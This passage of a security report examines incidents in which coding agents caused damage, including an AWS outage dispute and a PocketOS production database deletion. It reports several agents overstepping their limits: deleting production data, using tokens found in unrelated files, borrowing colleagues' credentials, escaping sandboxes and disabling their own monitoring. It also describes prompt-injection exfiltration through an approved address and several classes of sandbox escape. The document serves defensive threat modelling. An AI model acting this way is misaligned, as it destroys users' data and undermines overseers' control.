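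Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, a named set of permissions, and Amazon said the same could happen with any developer tool or with manual work.

| Question | Financial Times report | Amazon's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a service fail? | Yes, for 13 hours | Yes, in a "brief" interruption | Agreed, though Amazon gives no length |
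| Did an AI tool take part? | Engineers let Kiro make changes | Yes, by coincidence | Agreed |
| Did Kiro delete the environment? | Yes | No direct answer | Unconfirmed |
| Was the access too broad? | The tool had the operator's permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" | Largely agreed |
| Did a second person have to approve? | No | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | Apparently agreed |
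| What was the cause? | The agent's actions | The misconfigured role | Disputed |
| Did AI tools cause a second AWS outage? | Yes, with Amazon Q Developer | No | Disputed |

An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second outage took place elsewhere in Amazon, outside the AWS business. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineers may have configured it differently that day. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

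Despite the argument over them, both accounts describe an AI tool working on a live system where someone had more access than they should have had. The Decoder says the new peer review rule fits poorly with Amazon's explanation, but the rule is compatible with either account, because a company that believed its access controls had failed would tighten them this way.

The damage was small. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and none of its computing, storage or database services failed. A database deletion four months later was much more serious for the people it affected and is better documented.

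### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described it in a long post the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it went as follows:

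1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It met a credential mismatch, so a login it needed did not work.
2. The agent did not stop to report the problem. It set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. Deleting a volume required an access token. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
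4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume belonged to production. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they vanished with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

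PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but only the people who made it knew that. Railway accepted the token for any operation, including deletion. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used authority that its owner had granted for something else. Nobody tricked the agent, though, so it was not a confused deputy in the full sense.

PocketOS probably passed the transition point when someone saved that token in a file the agent could read. The agent could already run commands, and Hackread reports that no person approved the deletion. The token was meant for managing domains, so saving it would not have seemed to affect the production database.

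### Railway's recovery and the argument over tokens

Railway recovered the data, and its chief executive told Crane so by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The deletion therefore caused an outage of several days, although many retellings imply that the data was lost permanently.

Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. That description is milder than the line Crane quotes from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and a business has to plan for that uncertainty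 as well as for the loss.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane says that every Railway token had full power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that a token could cover a whole account, a single workspace, or a single environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

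Crane and Abdelwahab can both be right, because they mean different kinds of limits. Railway's scopes restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do, and Abdelwahab mentions such permissions only for outside apps that a user authorizes. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But if the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, the token had to work in production, and even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the volume.

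Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, whether the request comes through the dashboard or directly from a program, and it also delays deleting the backups. Until that week, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but a direct request deleted the volume immediately and permanently. The change is a good one because it would help equally whether the request came from a mistaken agent, a mistaken engineer or a thief, provided that someone notices within two days.

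### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply began with a rule against guessing, in capital letters, and listed the principles the agent had violated. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and it made the story famous.

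The agent's admission of fault is very weak evidence of its reasons for the deletion. The model answered Crane's question from the text of the session and had no other access to what happened during the earlier steps. Given that record and Crane's question, one would expect a fluent admission of fault whatever computation had led to the deletion.

Some statements in the reply can be checked against the session record, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. Those statements may well be accurate, but the evidence for them is the record. The statements about guessing and deciding cannot be checked. Hackread says that the agent's instructions included a rule against guessing, so the word "guessed" may be in the explanation only because it was in the prompt. The reply also cites a rule against destructive commands, but as quoted, that rule covers Git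 commands, and deleting a database volume is not one.

Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. The central facts don't depend on that diagnosis, because Railway confirms that a request with a valid token, stored on the user's machine, deleted a production volume. But the AI's confession is the only explanation either company has given for how a staging task came to affect a production volume.

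Reading the reply as a confession also suggests the wrong fix. If the agent knew the rules and ignored them, the obvious response is to word them more forcefully. Despite the post's title, Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice and that limits have to be built into the access tokens and the systems that carry out deletions.

### If a person could have done it too

Amazon's argument also applies to PocketOS, since anyone who held that token could have deleted the volume. Madden (2026) makes a similar case from a database toolmaker's perspective in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, which argues that such deletions are failures of tools, not agents.

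This view has a lot of merit because the access determined how bad the accident could get, and a company can reduce access much more reliably than it can improve a model's judgement. Kyler Middleton, an engineer TechTarget interviewed about the AWS case, would not give people that much access without peer review either.

But the argument shows only that the worst outcome is the same for a person and an agent. Risk also depends on how often each uses the access badly, which can differ enormously even when their permissions are identical. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it checked.

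Researchers have begun to measure the agents' side of the comparison. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests in folders where it was possible to do too much. They call an action *op* overeager if it meets two conditions:

*op* ∉ *A*, and *op* either changes something or reads something sensitive

Here *A* is the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted the credentials. They also tidied the folder, so a test that checked only whether the task was completed would have recorded a success.

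Across 500 scenarios, the share of runs with an overeager action depended on both the host program and the model:

| Host program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands stops to ask the user before continuing, while the other three ran with their permission checks off. The same Claude model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. This supports Amazon to the extent that the setup matters more than the model, but the setup here is part of the AI tool, and an engineer working by hand has no such setup.

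These percentages do not describe ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues included only scenarios in which a reckless script would do more harm than a careful one. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were false alarms. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, stating what the agent was allowed to do cut Claude Code's rate with Sonnet 4.6 from 15.8% to 3.9%. The effect was much weaker in the full benchmark, where other details also varied.

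### Borrowed credentials

One experiment closely resembles the PocketOS sequence. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another model continue it by playing the user and supplying command results. In the continuation, the simulated user asked the agent to publish a change. The agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file.

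The three models tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of 100 runs. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that switching accounts "might be risky" and switched anyway. When the simulated user objected to its using the colleague's account, the agent logged in to that account again to undo the change. In some runs the agent never found the colleague's credential, so the rate among runs where it did must be higher.

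Lim and Neo cite a similar case from real use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked it only to keep the job alive.

Failed logins are common, so agents could borrow keys repeatedly even at a rate of 1%. If a company's agents had 200 failed logins in a year with a usable key nearby, they would borrow a key twice at the lowest rate measured and twelve times at the highest. Most of those borrowings would do no harm. The risk depends on what the key can open, and the company may not know that any better than PocketOS did.

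Neither study measured people in the same situations, so nobody yet knows whether agents overstep more often than people do, or by how much. People also delete the wrong database, but an engineer who has a key for managing domains usually knows what it is for and would need an unusual reason to try it on a database. Companies have relied on that knowledge when giving staff broader permissions than their work required, but an agent with the same permissions has only the information in its prompt.

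### Speed and the second approval

The volume would have disappeared just as quickly if Crane had typed the same request, so speed, the difference that people mention first, is easy to misdescribe. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files from a developer's machine in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to a kind of link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. A faulty clean-up script written by a person could have followed the same links just as fast.

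An agent gets through the steps before a deletion faster than a person does. A person in Crane's position would have had to find a token, look up how to delete a volume from outside the dashboard, and write the request. Each step gives that person, or a colleague, a chance to notice that something is wrong. A person would also probably have used the dashboard, where Railway allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used a route that few people use by hand and that didn't have this protection.

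Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Abdelwahab offers no data, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent, but the DeepSeek run that used the colleague's account a second time is an example of an agent carrying on.

The missing second approval is harder to assess, because requiring two people to agree also protects against human error. Its absence at AWS supports Amazon's view that the company's controls had failed. But the requirement works differently when an engineer hands a problem to an agent, because there is no plan yet for a colleague to read, as there would be if the engineer had proposed the change. Amazon describes its new safeguard as "mandatory peer review for production access", which doesn't specify whether the colleague reviews the access or each change made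 with it. If the colleague reviews only the access, they could approve it before the agent has proposed deleting anything.

Amazon's next dispute with the Financial Times, in March 2026, was about outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was for. On Amazon's description, "user error" is a fair name for the shopping-site incident, because a person acted on the advice. The phrase fits the earlier AWS outage much less well if, as the Financial Times reported, Kiro chose the deletion and carried it out.

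A threat model should therefore list the agent separately, even where it has the same permissions as an engineer. The engineer's entry already covers the damage the agent can do, but the likelihood of that damage, the way it would happen and some of the safeguards that would help are different.

### More deletions since the summer of 2026

The accidents have continued with newer models. At the end of July, Antipov reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. This agent also wrote that it was to blame. In a post the same day, Madden mentioned an agent that deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure, and another that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots.

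Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished television season after someone gave it access to the production server. In television, "production server" may just mean the machine that holds the show's files, but an agent with access to it could still delete the only finished version of months of work.

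These are mostly brief press reports based on what the victims said, and companies have good reason to keep such accidents quiet. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It verified 344 cases in which agents damaged an organization, and 188 of them (55%) involved no outside attacker. A survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations. Cyera sells security products for AI, the security vendor Zenity commissioned the survey, and both counts include agents that don't write code. They are decent evidence that accidents are a large part of the problem, but they don't show how often coding agents cause them.

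### Whether an accident is a security matter

A security specialist could accept all of this and still object that accidents are another team's responsibility. Threat models traditionally concern adversaries, who choose their targets and adapt to defences. Reliability engineers already handle mistakes with backups and careful procedures for changes. A threat model that tried to cover every possible mistake would never be finished, and it might draw attention away from attackers.

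Published frameworks mostly follow that division. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* observes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its list for AI agents in 2026 assume an attacker. OWASP's 2026 list for agents includes "Rogue Agents", whose behaviour drifts without an attacker's control, and records some accidental deletions. Cyera considers these edge cases in a framework built around adversaries.

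Incident databases classify these cases less consistently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the Kiro outage, by automatic classification, under the safety and limitations of AI systems, a separate category from privacy and security. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* tags the PocketOS deletion "Robustness & digital security". A search limited to security categories could therefore find the PocketOS deletion and miss the Kiro outage.

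The usual definition of information security supports including them. It covers keeping data secret (confidentiality), keeping it correct (integrity) and keeping systems usable (availability), and it doesn't require a loss of any of these to be intentional. AWS lost availability for 13 hours, and PocketOS lost access to its live data for days.

There is also a practical reason: an accident and an attack can use the same route. If an outsider had planted a prompt injection in a file that the PocketOS agent read during its staging task, the agent could have reached the same token, and Railway would have handled the same request in the same way. A team that classified the deletion as a reliability problem might restore the data and apologize to its customers but leave the token where it was.

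The specialist is still right that accidents and attacks need different standards of protection. A clearer instruction that prevents nine accidents out of ten is worth having, but an attacker can search for the cases it misses by rewording the injected text until the agent complies. Removing the token from the file protects against both. Teams can keep their threat models to a manageable length by limiting the accidents they include to those in which an agent uses authority that an outsider could also reach through it. They can leave the rest, such as bugs in the code it writes, to testing and review.

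## Sandboxes and approval prompts: how far they limit the risk

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, and an approval prompt lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, so either could in principle take the agent out of a team's threat model. A sandbox can do this if it contains nothing worth stealing and no program outside it acts on the agent's files. Approval prompts are much less reliable because people approve almost everything.

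### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine the agent still shares. The most important part is the kernel, the operating system's core, which opens files and network connections for every program.

With operating-system rules, the agent runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel checks its requests against a list of permitted folders and connections. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts. A container gives the agent its own set of files but still uses the machine's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs a second, stripped-down kernel, and the agent's requests go only to that kernel.

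| Kind of isolation | What has to hold | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The list of rules, and the machine's kernel | 6–30 ms |
| Container | The machine's kernel, and the limits on any shared folders | About 300 ms |
| Small virtual machine | The program that runs the virtual machine, and the limits on any shared folders | About 100 ms |

Wang and Zheng (2026) report these times in *Sandlock*, which presents their own sandbox. It uses operating-system rules and is the fastest of the group. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a third of a second for each would be annoying. A sandbox that stays open for the whole session adds that delay only once.

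In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs and considers containers weaker than microVMs, but does not rank microVMs against rules enforced by the operating system's kernel, because the better choice depends on the threat. Kernel rules are enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake, but they may not stop hostile code that exploits a flaw in the kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from Sandlock's threat model.

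Convenience often determines which sandbox a vendor chooses. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they start slowly and use too much memory, and containers because they run only Linux programs. Cursor chose Seatbelt, the Mac's built-in rule system, although it has been deprecated since 2016. Virtual machines also hide the agent from a company's security software. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, customers' security teams asked why their tools could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

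Anthropic uses all three kinds of isolation across its products. In May 2026, it reported that the standard components had held but the parts it had written itself had failed. In July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown Cowork breaking out and reaching files on the Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem. Willison (2026), who praised Anthropic's account, complains that few sandbox products are documented well enough for users to judge how far to trust them.

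The agent may also try to escape the sandbox. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" do so to finish a task, and expects more capable models to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked another company, and that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

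### Protecting the machine and protecting the data

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The south boundary separates the sandbox from the developer's machine and protects that machine, for example from an agent that installs malware or deletes files. The north boundary separates the sandbox from the internet and other computers. It protects against an agent that sends out data from the sandbox or attacks outsiders.

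A sandbox may limit file access well but network access poorly. An agent in a microVM with open internet access can't delete the developer's home folder, but it can upload the whole project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that each limit depends on the other. An agent without network limits could send out any keys it can read, and one without file limits could change files that let it out of the sandbox and then use the network.

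SideKernel is stricter about what the agent can reach on the Mac. It shares the current project folder, where the agent may read, change or destroy anything, and hides the rest of the disk. The agent's login stays outside the sandbox, where a small program adds it to each request to the model. SideKernel also has a switch that blocks all network traffic except to Anthropic's servers. Prasakis also accepted some risk for convenience. Any network service the agent opens inside the sandbox, even a malicious one, automatically becomes available on the Mac.

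A file or network limit can stop an attack that the model has no way to recognize. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included steps for sending out cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A file limit could have kept the credentials out of reach, and a network limit could have blocked the upload.

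### A sandbox that held while the files leaked

Claude Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses. These had to include Anthropic's own servers, because the agent needed them to reach its model. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how an attacker could use that access.

The attack began with a file in the folder that the user had shared with the agent. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic was on its list of approved destinations.

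The file and network boundaries both worked as designed. The agent opened no file outside the shared folder and contacted no forbidden address, but any file in the folder could still be sent out. Anthropic fixed this with a program that lets requests through to its servers only if they carry the session's own token. The company now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

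Coding agents have the same weakness if they use a model on someone else's servers. SideKernel's network switch, for instance, still allows traffic to the address that Cowork's files passed through. Wang and Zheng call a list of approved addresses "necessary but not sufficient" and prefer rules that also specify the type of request and the exact page. But Sandlock can apply such rules to encrypted traffic only if the programs inside it accept a certificate that lets it read their messages.

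They also suggest splitting a task into stages, so that one stage reads outsiders' text without network access and another uses the network without seeing that text. This would have stopped the Cowork leak, but it takes planning. Wang and Zheng also acknowledge that a single step often needs private data, outside text and network access at the same time.

### Programs outside the sandbox that trust the agent's files

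Data and instructions can both leave a sandbox, data through the network and instructions through the project folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

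Ordinary development software constantly loads or runs files from the project folder. A code editor, for example, may load the project's tasks or start the copy of Python it finds there. Trusting a project creates a similar danger, but here the agent can write the dangerous settings long after the developer has looked at the folder and trusted it.

Cohen and colleagues found four kinds of weakness:

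- **Incomplete block lists.** The sandbox allowed everything except certain actions, and the list had gaps.
- **Project settings that run code.** A program outside the sandbox acted on settings or tools the agent had changed. Four of the seven reports fit this description.
- **Commands approved by name.** The product treated a command as safe without checking its options, which could make it do something else.
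- **Background services.** The agent asked a privileged service on the machine to do what the agent itself could not.

Cursor's developers fixed the flaws in their product. OpenAI fixed a command-approval flaw in Codex and paid a reward for it as a high-severity bug. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating because it considered the attacks difficult. For at least one, it reasoned that the attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. That requirement makes the attack harder, but developers often open strangers' projects. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

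Cursor had already recognized part of the problem in February, when Betts and colleagues published rules that barred the agent from changing several editor settings and the files where Git keeps its hooks. One of the July attacks got past rules of this kind. Zed, another code editor, blocks its agent by default from writing to Git's folder or outside the project. Such rules are useful, but no vendor can list every file that some program on a developer's machine might run.

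A virtual machine does not solve this, because programs outside it can also open the shared folder. If the developer opens the finished project in an ordinary editor, the editor reads the agent's files with the developer's full permissions. As a partial remedy, Sandlock can hold the agent's changes aside until someone accepts or discards them, so a person can inspect them before any outside program reads them. The reviewer would have to check the settings files as carefully as the source code.

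Cohen and colleagues therefore say that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that another program later trusts. A team can remove a sandboxed agent from its threat model only if it has also accounted for those programs.

### Security controls that arrive with the agent

A company with hundreds of developers can't expect each of them to set up a sandbox well. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether a company could ship security controls as part of an agent's configuration.

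Gore ran 23 basic tests on Claude Code and Codex with every action allowed, then added four controls and ran the tests again. A pass counted as one point and a mixed result as half a point.

| Control | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for hostile content | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% |
| Scanner for malicious skills | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% |
| Ban on deletion commands | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% |
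| Operating-system sandbox | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% |

The content filter reacted in only one of the nine tests meant for it. It also misclassified the skill scanner as a prompt injection and broke the scan, so Gore dropped the filter. Gore then built the other three controls into a version of Pi, an open-source agent, that a developer can install with one command. This version scored 100% in those three categories, the same as Claude Code with the controls added separately.

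The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the sandbox scores rest on only six tests. Claude Code improved from 3.5 points to 6. Gore designed the tests to check whether each control worked at all, not whether it would withstand a determined attacker. For example, the ban on deletion commands checks a command before the host program runs it, but an agent could delete the file by another method. The sandbox is harder to avoid because the kernel enforces it and the agent can't lift it during the session. This also protects against the earlier Copilot flaw, which let the agent rewrite its own approval setting.

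One unplanned result may be more useful than the scores. Gore asked Pi, running without the added controls, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi does not support MCP servers, so it searched the disk, found Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that restricted Pi to its own folders could have prevented this. Without one, a team that reviews each agent's settings separately could miss that one agent can change another's.

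Gore also had trouble with the network limits. The sandbox's address filter clashed with Codex's own and never worked. Claude Code lost its connection until Gore approved the addresses of both Anthropic and Datadog, a monitoring service. Given the Cowork leak, a team should ask what an agent could send through approved addresses like these.

### How many developers use a sandbox

Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among those users, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

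The 33 current and former sandbox users most often complained about network connections (eight people), having to set up their tools and logins again (eight) and sharing files with the sandbox (seven). Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the benefit did not justify the effort for their work.

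Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real adoption rate to be considerably lower. However, some sandbox use may not have been counted. Seven of those who "never" used a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share who used a sandbox would rise to 33 of 68, or nearly half.

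Betts and colleagues report that, in actual use, a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in its sandbox in February 2026. The survey counted people rather than requests, so this figure doesn't confirm it, but both suggest that many agents were running without a sandbox.

### Why people approve almost everything

Developers who don't use a sandbox may rely on approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

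A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command does, including matters of taste, and the rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many dangerous commands users miss.

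Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

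The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its Auto mode. The rate for developers protecting their own data could be well above 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although tiredness with the study itself may explain some of it.

There are good reasons to expect such a decline. Each harmless prompt makes the next seem more likely to be harmless. Refusing interrupts the work, while approving takes one keystroke. Betts and colleagues add that developers who run several agents at once have to switch between unrelated tasks to answer each prompt. A prompt also shows only the command, not what the agent has changed in the files that the command runs.

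Many developers respond by removing the prompts. According to Anthropic, experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupt the agent more often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For 43%, the rule covered a whole scripting language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command.

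In theory, a fault in an agent running in Manual mode can't cause harm unless a person approves the command. If that person stops one dangerous command in twenty, a team should not count on approval to prevent much harm. It would be safer to treat the agent as having already passed the transition point.

### What a sandbox does to the prompts

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions that stay inside it. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better.

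The remaining prompts should also be more worth reading. In Cursor, most are requests to use the internet. But fewer prompts would not make people good reviewers. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the protection has to come from the sandbox's limits.

A careless approval can remove those limits too. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agents kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked. Cursor now tells the agent which limit stopped the command and sometimes recommends asking for wider permissions. This makes the sandbox easier to use, but a hijacked agent can also ask for wider permissions.

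The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, with no process outside that could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the machine. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, but an MCP server outside the virtual machine has whatever access the user's account gives it.

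### A model as the reviewer

In Auto mode, the classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to approve a command. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The PocketOS deletion raised a similar question of what a request authorizes, which a rule about dangerous commands cannot settle.

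Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who approves everything, but Anthropic says it may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't replace keeping keys out of the sandbox.

Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes production changes themselves. Its own experiment suggests that this will work only if approval requests are rare. A developer who sees one production change a day has time to read it, but is likely to miss the same change if it is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

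## Which rule for placing the boundary fits the cases

Sandboxes and approval prompts lower the risk from a coding agent but seldom remove it, so a team still has to decide which of its tools need their own entry in the threat model. Security writers have suggested several simple rules for this. Different rules place the boundary where a tool can execute actions, where people stop approving each step, where a tool exposed to hostile text can also reach private data or sensitive systems, or where a tool holds credentials for live systems. The rules give different answers for most of the cases described so far.

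### Rules about execution and approval

Two candidate rules come from the autonomy levels of Jha and colleagues. One places the boundary at L3, where a tool starts to execute actions, and the other at L4, where nobody approves each step.

The execution rule has support from security testers. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of tests, recommends treating arbitrary code execution as the highest-impact risk in any agent an attacker can reach. Most of the agents tested were connected to chat systems, though NVIDIA thinks the findings apply to other agents too. A tool that only edits files may also count if it can write to a file that another program will run.

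The approval rule is more doubtful. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* argues that more autonomy makes a system harder to predict but not necessarily more dangerous, because most of the risk lies in the tools the system can use. If none of those tools can do anything sensitive, an attacker who manipulates the model can mainly make it produce false information.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

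Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the best-known rule about hostile text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send the private data out. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the instruction. Even the ability to load an image can be enough to send data out, because the image's address can contain stolen text.

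Willison prefers this to buying a filter, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. But Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that the trifecta covers only data theft. An injected agent with tools can do more serious harm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to those other harms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

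- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or publishing a package. Any agent with the lethal trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, so the Rule of Two covers every case the trifecta does, plus some sabotage. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, which can be a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it could search the internet, then permanently lose its outward connection before it opens internal systems.

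Meta says that the rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection, but that an agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes or have excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change some production systems with little human involvement. The agent satisfies the rule because a filter admits only data from trusted authors.

Willison liked the rule but found a flaw in it. Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

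### The credentials rule

A common piece of advice, with no single author, is to treat a tool as a security concern once it holds credentials for shared or live systems. OWASP tells teams not to let agents reach production credentials, deployment keys or organization-wide secrets from a development environment. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recommends that any keys a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

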